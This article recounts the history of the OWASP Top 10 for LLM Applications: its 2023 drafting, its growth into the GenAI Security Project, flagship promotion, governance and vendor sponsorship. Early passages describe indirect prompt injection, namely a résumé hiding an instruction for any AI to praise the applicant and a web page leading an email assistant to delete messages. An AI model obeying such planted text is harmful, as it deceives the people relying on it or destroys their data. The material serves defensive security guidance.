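# How the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications became the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a flagship project

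## How did a list of ten risks grow into a larger project?

In 2023, volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on software security, started the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to write a single ranked list of security risks. On March 27, 2025, OWASP announced that the project had become the OWASP GenAI Security Project and a "flagship", OWASP's label for projects of strategic importance (OWASP, 2025). The list became one of several "initiatives", or approved lines of work, within the larger project.

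### What an OWASP Top 10 is for

OWASP is a community of volunteers with more than 250 local chapters, and a US nonprofit, the OWASP Foundation, supports their work. Their best-known publication is the original OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first edition in the early 2000s, when most web developers had little idea how to make an application secure. A Top 10 gives such developers a place to start. Each entry defines a risk, describes how an attack might work and suggests defenses, and the ranking helps a team decide what to address first.

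A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request, or prompt. By early 2023 companies were building these models into their own software, where a model might read a customer's email or query a database. Some of the risks were old, but others, most clearly prompt injection, had no close match on OWASP's list for web applications.

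A job applicant could hide a line in a résumé telling any AI that reads it to describe the applicant as excellent. When a recruiter asks an LLM to summarize the résumé, the model receives the request and the résumé together as text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions, so it may well follow the applicant's. OWASP (2023) used this example in version 1.1 of the LLM list. It is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, rather than typing it into the chat as in a direct injection. The harm depends on what the model can do. If an assistant has access to a mailbox, a hidden instruction on a web page could get it to delete the user's emails.

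Injection attacks existed before LLMs. In a classic web attack, someone types a database command into a form and a careless application runs it. Steve Wilson, who started the LLM list, pointed out in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* that such attacks had been at the top of the web list for years. A programmer can stop database injection by keeping commands separate from data, but an LLM does not separate them. OWASP therefore concluded that no foolproof prevention exists inside the model. It mostly advised limiting the damage by giving the model as little access as possible, having a person approve actions such as sending email, and marking outside text as untrusted.

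John Sotiropoulos, a member of the project's core group, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* that prompt injection ranked first because developers face it whichever model they choose and however they use it. It is still first in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### A weekend draft and 260 volunteers

In the spring of 2023, Wilson was chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security. There was plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organized work on LLMs. Wilson describes what happened next in an O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and had ChatGPT summarize them. Then he gave ChatGPT some entries from the web list and asked it for an LLM list in the same format. He thought the result was interesting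 enough to send to Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, but didn't mention that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to go on.

Infosecurity Magazine reported soon after the list came out that Wilson had worked alone on this version 0.1 over one weekend, and did not mention ChatGPT. Several of the draft's entries, including insufficient access controls and improper error handling, would have fit on an older OWASP list. ChatGPT's share in the draft matters less than it might seem, because by version 0.5 the volunteers had replaced half of the ten entries and improved the rest.

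OWASP's board approved the project in May 2023, and Wilson announced it on May 23. In the announcement, which OWASP published, he argued that people had written a lot about LLM threats but nobody had put it into one vetted resource for programmers, and that the web list did not fit the new applications. He invited anyone interested to a one-hour kick-off call on May 31.

Wilson had thought "10 or 15 people in the world" might care, but in June he told Security Boulevard that 260 had signed up. The group gave itself eight weeks to produce a first version, reasoning that developers were already building these applications with almost no guidance. Wilson expected the hard part to be getting more than 200 experts from different fields to agree on ten items.

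Version 0.5, the public preview, seems to have come out around July 1, 2023. OWASP's post about it places the project's announcement "just five weeks ago", which points to the last days of June, and in the document OWASP (2023) marked the entries as first published on July 1. Trend Micro's *Top 10 AI Security Risks According to OWASP* (2023) also gives July 1. The post's web address contains the date May 4, 2023, which can't be right because the project wasn't public until almost three weeks later.

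Version 1.0 followed on August 1, the date OWASP (2023) put on the slides. Members had brainstormed for a month and written up 43 possible threats, then voted in several rounds to get down to ten. Small teams worked over each entry before and after public review. The ten were:

1. Prompt injection
2. Insecure output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it)
3. Training data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from)
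4. Model denial of service (swamping a model with requests that are slow or costly to answer)
5. Supply chain vulnerabilities (weak points in models, data or software from outside suppliers)
6. Sensitive information disclosure
7. Insecure plugin design (add-ons that act on a model's requests without proper checks)
8. Excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have)
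9. Overreliance (trusting its output without oversight)
10. Model theft

*OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) reports that nearly 500 people had taken part by then, over 130 of them actively. The second figure is the better measure of how many people did the work. Membership had grown by about a third from 370 at version 0.5, but the project already had more than 100 active contributors at that stage. Infosecurity Magazine put the core team at 15.

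Version 1.1 came out on October 16, 2023. Ads Dawson, of the AI company Cohere, led the revision, which kept the same ten risks. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) explained that the volunteers dealt with 35 suggestions from the community, updated the examples and clarified the differences between similar risks. They also added a diagram showing where each risk arises in a typical LLM application.

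### Readers the list did not serve

Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that OWASP had always concentrated on software developers, and "that's who we intended this document for." But LLMs can also create risks for companies that don't build applications with them. Employees may be pasting confidential files into a public chatbot, and the person accountable for that is usually a security chief or a lawyer.

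Sandy Dunn, then chief information security officer at Quark IQ, had heard other security chiefs say they did not know where to start. In August 2023, the month version 1.0 of the Top 10 appeared, Dunn began writing a checklist for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*. OWASP (2023) introduced the checklist in the project's September newsletter as "our very first sub-project", with an official kick-off on September 28. OWASP's later press releases date the project's expansion to early 2024, when the checklist came out, but the work had started months before.

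*LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2024) addressed executives and the people in charge of privacy, compliance and legal matters, as well as security teams. The first full version, dated February 19, 2024, ran to 32 pages and covered 13 areas. Much of it dealt with matters a programmer could not fix in code. It told companies to catalog the AI services they already used and who owned them, decide who was accountable for AI risk, and publish rules on which tools employees could use for what. It also covered how to make the business case for an AI system, and warned that avoiding LLMs carried risks too, such as falling behind competitors. Dunn wrote that for many organizations the most pressing threat not involving an attacker was "Shadow AI", employees' use of unapproved tools.

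An early draft contained more legal material. The team found this material too centered on the United States and cut it back. Dunn thought it belonged with the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project on AI security.

OWASP formally broadened the project's scope on April 19, 2024, when it announced a new charter. The group would now produce resources for various audiences as well as the Top 10, an idea Wilson credited in the announcement to the checklist's reception. It would also cover generative AI, including systems that make images, audio or code, rather than only LLMs. The announcement also named people to lead standards work, translation and outreach to industry. In May, the project description in OWASP's code repository still limited the scope to "only LLM Application Security".

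The project then added research groups. In June 2024 it started one on exploit generation, to find out how well LLMs can write working attacks on newly disclosed software flaws and how defenders might detect those attacks. The list covers attacks on LLM applications, but this group studied LLMs as tools for attacking any software, which also matters to defenders whose products contain no AI. The project next called for volunteers to test LLMs for weaknesses. By the end of October, OWASP counted four working groups, on risk and exploit data, threat intelligence, secure adoption of AI, and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws).

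Three guides came out of this work that fall, and OWASP (2024) presented them together in a press release on October 31.

The deepfake guide was for organizations that might receive a forged voice or video, such as one of an executive making a request. The team considered detection software too immature to depend on and recommended sound security procedures instead. Even organizations that don't run their own models can need this advice.

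A guide for managers covered how to set up an AI security "center of excellence", a standing group of security, legal, data science and operations staff who write policy and train employees. The Top 10 describes for developers what can go wrong in an application, but it doesn't cover who in the company should decide whether to deploy it. The guide was an attempt to help with that.

The solutions landscape was for buyers. It sorted open-source and commercial security products into categories and matched them to the risks on the Top 10, so that a team could look up what was available for each one.

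In November OWASP (2024) released a new edition of the list and opened a sponsorship program, and in December OWASP (2024) launched an initiative on AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions through tools with some autonomy. OWASP (2025) published the red-teaming guide on January 22, 2025, for the people who test a system, with separate advice for data scientists, security staff, ethics specialists and lawyers. It covers faults in the model, such as bias and toxic output, and in the software around it, such as exposed data. The guide is more useful once there is a system to test, while developers can use the Top 10 earlier, when they are designing an application.

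The community had grown as well. In October 2024, OWASP reported just over 500 experts and 5,500 members. The March 2025 press release gave the current numbers as over 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 members. One OWASP history of the project dates these larger figures to early 2024, but they almost certainly belong to 2025.

### What the project called itself

The name changed more slowly than the work, and not in a straight line. These are the names in the project's own announcements:

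| Date | Announcement | Name |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2023 | OWASP, launch | OWASP Top 10 List for Large Language Model Applications |
| April 19, 2024 | OWASP, new charter | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Project |
| October 31, 2024 | OWASP, three guides | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Application Security Project |
| November 19, 2024 | OWASP, new edition of the list | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and Generative AI Project |
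| December 15, 2024 | OWASP, AI agents | LLM and Generative AI Security Project |

The name change was less orderly than this suggests. The October 31 release uses several names, and its closing paragraph about the project already includes "Generative AI". So does the announcement of the center-of-excellence guide from earlier that month, in OWASP's archive of posts. By December, three months before the official change, the project had dropped "Top 10" and was using a name very close to its eventual one, but "Top 10" returned in January.

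The project was originally called the "OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications", as OWASP's current page for the list states. After the renaming, IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* mistakenly reported that it had begun in May 2023 as the "OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Generative AI List". The mistake is understandable, because OWASP's March 2025 press release used that name for what was being renamed. However, the 2023 announcement mentions only large language models, and the project took on generative AI as a subject with its April 2024 charter.

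On February 25, 2025, Steve Springett, vice chair of OWASP's Global Board, wrote to colleagues about promoting the project to flagship status. *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Springett, 2025) still listed the project under its short name, "OWASP Top 10 for LLM".

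## What is flagship status, and how did the project get it?

Springett's email concerned a label that OWASP keeps separate from its maturity levels, which grade how finished a project is. The levels are Incubator, Lab and Production. OWASP's *Project Handbook*, which still has "DRAFT" at the top, describes an Incubator project as an experiment whose leaders are still working out the design. A Lab project has produced something valuable that is reliable for most uses but needs some polish. A Production project is highly reliable and has good documentation, preferably in more than one language.

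Flagship status is "an indication of the project's strategic importance to the OWASP mission", so in principle a project at any level can have it. According to the handbook, the Project Committee recommends candidates to OWASP's Global Board. The committee is a group of volunteers who look after projects and review their promotions. According to OWASP's *Global Board* page, members elect the board's seven directors for two-year terms.

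Flagship used to be the top maturity level, above Incubator and Labs, and it meant organizations could depend on the project. In a post about these levels, OWASP (2013) expected flagship leaders to promote their projects, follow the community's comments and keep the work active. On April 30, 2014, the board moved every flagship down to Labs and required each to pass an evaluation to regain the title. OWASP (2014) admitted that several flagships had been languishing and said the board wanted to present projects "in a more honest light". The Production level now means mostly what flagship used to mean.

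In the March 2025 press release, Andrew van der Stock, the OWASP Foundation's executive director, gave a description of flagship status closer to the old one. He said in the OWASP announcement that promotion is rare and that the board must vote to confirm it "after a thorough evaluation". A flagship has to be "mature, active, and strategic to our core mission".

This is hard to reconcile with the handbook. The OWASP AI Exchange became a flagship in the same month, and it was an Incubator project, which OWASP defines as experimental, when Springett nominated it. Van der Stock probably meant "mature" in the everyday sense. "Mature" describes the LLM Top 10 better, since it was a Lab project and had already published several versions of its list, but it had not reached Production either.

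Promotion seems to be rare. OWASP's *Other Projects* page names 15 flagships, including the original Top 10, while OWASP's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 250 active projects. In April 2026, a year after the promotion, the page still listed the LLM Top 10, by its old name, as a Lab project and the AI Exchange as an Incubator project, so neither is among the 15. The impact report labels both "Flagship Project", so the page is most likely out of date.

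### The email thread of February 2025

The AI Exchange had a strong case that month, based mainly on its work on formal standards rather than on maturity levels. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, its founder, Rob van der Veer (2025), told the board on February 16 that the AI Exchange had contributed its security framework to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and to the security standard for the European Union's AI Act. The working group for the EU standard had approved its text, which had gone out for consultation on February 7. Van der Veer wanted OWASP to publicize this in March, and several directors agreed.

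The board met on February 25. The agenda, in OWASP's *February 2025 Videoconference* (2025), set aside 15 minutes for van der Veer's standards work but had no motion on flagships. The same day, Springett wrote to the Project Committee, asking it to review the LLM Top 10 and the AI Exchange and, if they met the criteria, to recommend them to the board. He copied in the board and the leaders of both projects. He wrote that both projects had shown progress, community engagement and a fit with OWASP's mission.

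Starr Brown, the Foundation's director of projects, answered the next morning. She said she would add the AI Exchange to the committee's reviews and explain the "standardization / legislative reasons" why it was about to attract attention. She also said the LLM Top 10's core team was going to rebrand it as the GenAI Security Project, and planned to use the old and new names together for a year so that people would still recognize it. She expected the new name to go live at the beginning of March.

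Scott Clinton, one of the LLM project's leaders, wrote that afternoon to offer the committee an updated "project business review". He gave figures on the growth of the project's community, downloads and sponsors, and reminded everyone that the renaming responded to the committee's earlier feedback. The Top 10 list would become one initiative alongside the others.

On February 27, Björn Kimminich reported that the committee had met the day before and concluded that flagship status was separate from the maturity levels and did not need its endorsement. The committee considered the decision the board's alone, because it could involve "strategic or political factors" that the committee had no insight into. Kimminich personally welcomed the name change, which he said made it more obvious that this was an umbrella project.

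Springett disagreed about the procedure. He replied that he had gone to the committee because, under its charter, it evaluates requests for flagship status and brings a recommendation to the board. If the committee lacked the necessary insight, he argued, OWASP should take that sentence out of the charter. He then said he would bring a motion to promote both projects.

The draft handbook supports Springett's argument, since it gives the committee the same role. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), adopted by the board, contains the binding rules for projects, but it doesn't settle the matter because it has no rule on flagships. Kimminich also had a point. A committee of project volunteers can judge whether a tool works or a guide is good, but it is less able to judge how much OWASP could gain from a role in European standards.

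The committee discussed the two proposals but declined to make a recommendation, and nobody in the thread presented an evaluation of either project. If the "thorough evaluation" van der Stock mentioned took place, the directors or the Foundation's staff presumably did it in the four weeks that followed.

OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *Top 10 LLM Applications Newsletter* (2025) for March confirms that the board promoted the project, but it isn't clear on which day the directors voted or how many were in favor. The board's regular March meeting was on the 25th, two days before the announcement, but OWASP's *March 2025 Videoconference* (2025) is a blank agenda template with "Motion to TBA" under new business. OWASP's *Board Summary* (2025), the slides staff prepared for the board that month, has a section on projects that covers old code repositories, shared tools and town hall meetings, but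 not flagships. The directors can also vote electronically and read the result into the minutes later.

### Why the project changed its name

By early 2025 the project was publishing guides on deepfakes, red teaming and AI agents, but it was still usually called some version of "Top 10 for LLM". Someone who heard that the OWASP Top 10 for LLM had published advice on deepfakes might well look for deepfakes among the ten risks and not find them.

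OWASP's own writing did not clearly separate the list from the organization that produces it. In the November 2024 press release, OWASP described the new edition of the list as an update of the "Top 10 for LLM Applications and Generative AI Project". In the next sentence it invited companies to sponsor the "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Apps and GenAI Project", meaning the whole organization. A reader could have concluded that companies were paying to support the ranking itself, which is supposed to be neutral.

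Clinton told the committee that the change would "maintain the integrity" of the Top 10 list as a separate product. With its own name, the umbrella project could publish guides on any subject without calling them part of a Top 10, and "Top 10" could again refer only to the ranked list of ten risks. The list would also have the same standing as the project's other initiatives.

The drawback of changing the name was that people knew the old one, which explains the year of co-branding. This had already begun by the time Brown described it, as the February newsletter was titled *OWASP Gen AI Security Project / Top 10 LLM Applications Newsletter* (2025). Under its project policy, the Foundation must also approve any change of name.

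Brown said the core team initiated the rebranding, while Clinton and Kimminich said it came from the committee. These accounts are compatible, because the committee seems to have proposed renaming the project, and the team, which had been moving in that direction since its 2024 charter, chose the name and planned the change.

### The announcement of March 27, 2025

The official announcement came a few weeks later than Brown had expected. OWASP said it changed the name mainly because the original list was popular and the project's focus had widened. It also mentioned the charter and the newer initiatives, but not the committee's feedback.

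The wider focus explains the name change much better than popularity does, since popularity would normally be a reason to keep a name. The committee's concern that the umbrella project was hard to recognize as one also helps explain the change. The headline "OWASP Top 10 for LLM is now the GenAI Security Project" made it sound as if the list had turned into something else, but the list continued.

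Wilson, by now co-chair with Clinton, said that with the expansion the project could address AI agents specifically. Clinton wanted the project to keep an up-to-date map of agent systems, the threats to them and the available defenses. OWASP did not mention in the release that the AI Exchange had also become a flagship project.

Clinton also said that the project had gone "from a lab initiative to one of only a few flagship projects" in 18 months. A later biography, CyberRisk Alliance's *Scott Clinton*, gives the time as 20 months and calls the project OWASP's "fastest-ever Flagship". Neither number matches the time since the project began, since Wilson announced it on May 23, 2023, 22 months before the press release.

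The shorter figures may come from different starting dates. Twenty months is about right if the count starts with version 1.0 of the list, on August 1, 2023. Eighteen months goes back to late September 2023, and Clinton's wording suggests that he may have been counting from the project's promotion to Lab status. The project took 22 months to go from public launch to flagship status.

That is still quick. The AI Exchange took about 29 months, counting from October 2022. To check whether the project's promotion was the fastest ever, one would need the start and promotion dates of every other flagship, and a rule for treating projects that lost the title in 2014 and later regained it. The biography provides neither.

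### Two flagships for AI security

OWASP now had two flagship projects on the security of AI. The older one began in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide, seven months before Wilson announced the LLM list, and van der Veer renamed it the AI Exchange a year later to emphasize international collaboration. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, its team compares the two projects roughly as follows:

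| | AI Exchange | GenAI Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems it covers | All kinds, including rule-based expert systems | Generative AI |
| Form | One publication of over 200 pages | A collection of documents |
| Updates | Continuous | At specific times |
| Emphasis | Threats and controls, more technical | A broader range of topics |

The AI Exchange also covers privacy. Its team has given up copyright, so anyone can reuse the text without crediting it, which suits the team's work on standards. By its own count, the team has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the standard for the EU's AI Act.

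The AI Exchange drew up this comparison, which unsurprisingly favors it. Continuous updates are useful for someone who wants the latest advice, but a company that has to show an auditor which rules it followed may prefer a document with a version number and a date. The basic division of subject matter is still clear. If a bank uses a non-language model to flag suspicious payments, a criminal might adjust payments little by little until the model stops flagging them. The AI Exchange covers this kind of attack, called evasion, which a list of risks in LLM applications isn't meant to cover. A company deciding who should approve its employees' use of chatbots will find more in the GenAI Security Project's governance material.

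The AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project overlap most on LLMs. Both cover prompt injection, poisoned training data, supply chain weaknesses and the risks of agents. The AI Exchange handles some of the overlap by explaining a subject briefly and linking to more detail elsewhere. Its section on agents, for instance, links to the GenAI Security Project's guide on agent threats. The *AI Exchange Charter* committed the team early on to producing a single coherent publication and aligning it with the LLM Top 10, among others.

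A newcomer may still wonder where to begin, since the AI Exchange describes itself as "the go-to single resource" and OWASP's impact report calls the GenAI Security Project a global leader in guidance on generative AI. The AI Exchange's role is also somewhat unclear. Its charter stresses that it aims to "drive standards", not set one, but OWASP reported that in 2025 it had "effectively set the standard for AI security" through the AI Exchange. OWASP's inventory also has more than a dozen smaller AI projects, including a testing guide, a vulnerability scoring system and another Top 10, on machine learning.

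The two flagships work together in dealings with other organizations. In March 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another group that produces AI security guidance, offered OWASP a seat on its technical steering committee. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, Van der Veer (2025) suggested that Clinton join him and Aruneesh Salhotra, a co-leader of the AI Exchange, on the call to discuss who should represent OWASP.

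### MOSAIC and the problem of too much guidance

Organizations outside OWASP also write AI security guidance. On April 21, 2026, the AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, brought several of them together in Arlington, near Washington, where they formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). Besides OWASP and SANS, the founding participants include the US standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

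The organizers complained that a practitioner can open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk". Rob T. Lee of SANS said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from different sources. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) also cites a survey in which 27 percent of organizations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. The survey is weak evidence for the complaint, and less convincing than the example of the ten definitions, because teams can lack skills for many reasons unrelated to conflicting documents.

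MOSAIC's participants plan to share what they are working on in a standard format and to agree on what basic words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" mean. They do not intend to write another framework. The AI Exchange has contributed a shared taxonomy built on OpenCRE, an OWASP catalog of requirements that appear in more than one security standard. The taxonomy links matching terms and controls, so someone reading about a threat in one organization's document can find what the others recommend. This could help even if the organizations never agree on much, because they can link two definitions without choosing between them.

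Van der Veer was modest about MOSAIC when he wrote to OWASP's board on May 7. He had said in the press release that the participants agreed "to coordinate as a collective", but in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026) he wrote that MOSAIC was not a collective and had no identity of its own. He thought it would at worst be a map of a few initiatives and a list of issues to align on, and that at best many organizations would join and the field would speak with "one voice".

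The participants had chosen GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, as their meeting place, and van der Veer wanted OWASP to host the repository. More than two weeks after the forum, the repository did not yet exist. He asked the directors to speed up the approval because he worried that one of the other organizations would start its own repository. Springett replied that OWASP's staff were already handling the setup.

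## Who runs the project, and who pays for it?

The GenAI Security Project has its own board of directors, separate from the Global Board that made the project a flagship. Its rules are in its *Project Governance*, which adapts a "meritocratic" model by Ross Gardler and Gabriel Hanganu. Under that model, anyone may contribute, and people gain authority by doing so.

The project board approves budgets, appoints people to leading roles, settles disputes and represents the project to sponsors. Directors serve staggered two-year terms, so they don't all leave at once. A simple majority of the current board and core team elects them, and two-thirds of the board can remove one. The document also has a second passage on board terms, which gives a desired length of one year. That passage matches the one for the core team word for word, so it is probably a pasting error.

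The core team manages the project from week to week. Its members are initiative leads and people the board has appointed to operational or technical roles. Contributors, who don't go through a selection process, write the guides, and reviewers comment on drafts. The project names both in the publications they worked on. An initiative lead can ask a group of outside experts to check the results.

Anyone can give an opinion in a vote, but only the votes of directors, core team members and initiative leads are binding. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Leadership & Contributors* lists 15 people in these roles, including all five directors. The project's thousands of other members don't elect anyone, whereas OWASP's members elect the Global Board. The project board appoints part of the core team and the core team helps elect the board, so the leadership largely chooses its own successors. The board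 can also rewrite the governance document without anyone else's consent. A newcomer has one way to join the leadership without being appointed, which is to propose an initiative and win the vote on it.

The project makes most decisions by "lazy consensus" rather than by vote. A member posts a proposal on the contributors' Slack channel, and it stands if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. The wait gives volunteers in other time zones, or with little spare time, a chance to read it. If someone objects and discussion doesn't settle the matter, it goes to the initiative lead, then to the core team and finally to the board. Anything that affects the project's strategic direction or legal standing needs a vote.

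### How an initiative gets approved

Suppose a contributor called Maya wants the project to study AI voice assistants in call centers. She writes a one- or two-page proposal with her goals, a roadmap and the names of the people who will do the work. She would like $6,000 for phone lines and software licenses. Because every proposal must also include a version that costs nothing, she adds one in which volunteers test free assistants, so her initiative could go ahead without the money.

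The core team tries to review the proposal within four weeks, although it can take longer if the changes it wants need more research. In Maya's case, the team points out an overlap with the red-teaming initiative, asks her to narrow the scope, and checks that she has enough people to meet her deadlines. She revises the proposal and posts the final version in the core team's Slack channel.

The core team and the board then have 72 hours to vote. Because the vote is electronic, Maya needs a simple majority of everyone eligible, not just of those who take part, so she needs eight of the 15 votes. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, whereas under lazy consensus it would have counted in her favor.

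If Maya wins, she becomes an initiative lead and joins the core team, with a binding vote. She has to report progress every two weeks. Two-thirds of the core team or of the board can remove her. If she leaves and nobody takes over, the board decides whether to retire the initiative.

### The current initiatives

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Initiatives* page lists eight:

- **Top 10 for LLM and GenAI:** the ranked list of risks from which the project grew
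- **Agentic App Security:** the security of AI agents
- **AI Red Teaming:** guidelines for red teaming and evaluating LLMs
- **Threat Intelligence:** advice on threats and incident response for security operations teams
- **Secure Governance:** help for organizations that are adopting generative AI
- **Data Security:** protection of the data that LLMs use
- **AI Bill of Materials:** tools and standards for recording the components of an AI system
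- **AI Security Solutions:** a guide to the security products on the market

The project already had eight working groups in April 2025, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025). Since then, new work seems to have gone mostly into existing initiatives. The agent initiative, for instance, formed an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 to connect academics with industry and government. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported that the council plans to sponsor PhD work and keep a public list of research topics. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the initiative and sits on the project board, said its members still had to agree on how to work.

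### Wilson and Clinton

An early core team list on OWASP's website names Wilson as "Overall Lead", and he was still project lead in November 2024. He has left Contrast Security for Exabeam, another security company, where he is chief AI and product officer.

Clinton led outreach from April 2024 and was the project's co-lead by that November. By March 2025 Clinton and Wilson were co-chairs. Clinton's profile on the project's site lists board and advisory roles at several technology companies but doesn't name them or a current employer.

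It is less clear who chairs the project now. In a release of September 2, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) called Clinton "chair and co-founder" and Wilson a board member and the founder of the Top 10 for LLM. The leadership page still listed both as co-chairs. The release is probably right, because Wilson's biography on the leadership page seems not to have been updated for some time. It gives his older job title at Exabeam and credits him with assembling "over 400 experts", a number from the project's first year. A release of March 2026 still called Clinton "Co-Chair", so the change would have happened between March and September. However, the project's list of announcements doesn't mention a new chair, and whoever wrote the September release may have just shortened the titles.

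### What sponsors pay and what they get

The project began selling sponsorships in November 2024. OWASP explained that the Foundation provided operational resources but that these were limited. It offered three levels: Gold, Silver and Corporate, the last for companies that already sponsored OWASP as a whole. Only Gold and Silver remain. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* form gives these yearly prices:

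| Level | Over 1,000 employees | Up to 1,000 employees | Startups with under $30 million in venture funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $35,000 | $25,000 | $22,500 |
| Silver | $15,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists Gold support of the whole Foundation at $15,000. A large company pays more than twice that for Gold support of the GenAI Security Project.

The project has announced four groups of sponsors:

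| Announced | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Synack, HiddenLayer, Securiti, Mend.io, Lakera, Prompt Security, PromptArmor, Lasso Security, Pangea Security |
| April 2025 | Acuvity, ActiveFence, ByteDance, Cobalt, Protecto, SplxAI, Trend Micro, TrojAI, Unbound Security |
| March 2026 | Apiiro, Capsule, F5, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Starseer, Straiker, Tellus Digital |
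| September 2026 | F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security, Mondoo |

That makes 31 different companies, since F5 is listed twice as a new sponsor. It may have moved up a level, because the September release names it a Gold sponsor. The September group has two Gold and two Silver sponsors, so at the listed prices they pay a total of between $60,000 and $100,000 a year. The number of current sponsors is probably below 31, because some have left or now belong to other companies.

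In its March release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) named five former sponsors that larger companies had bought, among them Lakera (by Check Point) and Prompt Security (by SentinelOne). The purchases are evidence that large security companies wanted AI products. They are weaker evidence of how much the project's frameworks had shaped the market, which is what the project took them to show. The purchases also affect the project's income, because a sponsor's fee rises to match the size of its new owner. If a company with over 1,000 employees buys a startup that pays $22,500 for Gold sponsorship, it owes the project another $12,500 a year.

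According to its *Become A Sponsor* page, the OWASP GenAI Security Project offers sponsors their logo on the website and in everything it publishes, their own page, discounts on event sponsorship, joint webinars, and badges for their marketing. The money pays for operations, outreach and education, and some of it supports research such as data gathering and red teaming.

### Can guidance that vendors pay for stay neutral?

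Most sponsors sell security products and gain when customers worry about the risks those products address. Vendors also help write the guidance. Rock Lambros, who leads the Top 10 initiative with Wilson, works at the security company Zenity, and Dmitry Raidman, a co-lead of the AI Bill of Materials initiative, co-founded another, Cybeats. Itamar Golan was on the early core team while running Prompt Security, which became one of the first sponsors.

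Some of the project's guidance is about vendors. The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* commits the project to a "curated" directory of security tools, updated quarterly. The project also publishes criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor, while one of its sponsors, Cobalt, sells security testing of AI systems.

The September release shows why this can look awkward. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and one of its employees co-leads the list. In the release's section for sponsors and supporters, Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, told companies to start with the list's third entry, on giving AI too much power to act. The advice may well be good, and there is no sign that Zenity influenced the ranking, which the volunteers had compared with records of real incidents.

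Sponsors also use their connection to OWASP in advertising. Trend Micro's *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP* presents its Gold sponsorship as combining its expertise with OWASP's. The project's own website repeats some sponsor marketing. Its *Sponsors and Supporters* page credits Straiker's product with "99% detection accuracy" without indicating who measured it or how. Visitors could easily mistake this for OWASP's opinion.

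People who don't work for vendors also help run the project. Sandy Dunn is chief information security officer at Knowtion Health, and other core team members work for AbbVie, UnitedHealth Group and Salesforce. Excluding vendors would also deprive the project of what they learn from seeing attacks on many different customers. PromptArmor, for example, contributes its threat intelligence to the list.

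OWASP had similar trouble in 2015, when members complained that a vendor was using its Benchmark project, a set of tests for comparing tools that look for security flaws, for marketing. Several directors met the project's leaders and the vendor in October. On December 9, the board moved Benchmark back to Incubator status until it had several community supporters and was independent of any vendor. The board also decided to apply these two requirements to the promotion of all projects. In a letter, OWASP's executive director, Paul Ritchie, said the board was "not comfortable" with the way Benchmark, still "early stage and technically limited", had helped to promote an unnamed vendor's tool (OWASP, 2016).

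The GenAI Security Project would easily meet those requirements. Its sponsors compete with one another, so if one tried to skew the guidance toward its own product, the others would probably object. Competition helps much less with interests they share. For example, none of them would lose if a guide recommended buying a product when a free change to the software would be enough.

One of the project's safeguards is its licensing. By default, its documents carry a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and change them, provided they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The project prefers the more permissive MIT, BSD and Apache licenses for code. A critic who thinks a guide favors vendors can publish a corrected version, but the license doesn't affect what goes into the original.

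Most discussion happens on Slack, where any contributor can follow it, and the project promises to document major decisions publicly. Sensitive matters go to a private list. Publications show who worked on them, but not who argued for a particular sentence.

According to the sponsorship page, sponsorship "does not impact project governance", but the governance rules include no specific safeguards to ensure this. They don't require voters to step aside when their employer has a stake in the outcome, and they don't limit how many of the 15 voters may work for sponsors. The project board approves the budget, deals with sponsors, and has the final say in disputes.

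OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) policy fills part of the gap by requiring everyone who takes part in OWASP's work to declare conflicts, including apparent ones, and step away from related discussions and decisions. Stricter procedures apply only to the Foundation's directors, principal officers and employees, and to members of committees to which the Global Board has delegated powers. If one of these people works for a company that has an arrangement with OWASP, which presumably includes sponsorship, they must disclose it to the Global Board and leave the meeting while the others decide whether there is a conflict. The minutes record the result. Everyone covered by these procedures also signs a yearly statement that they will follow the policy.

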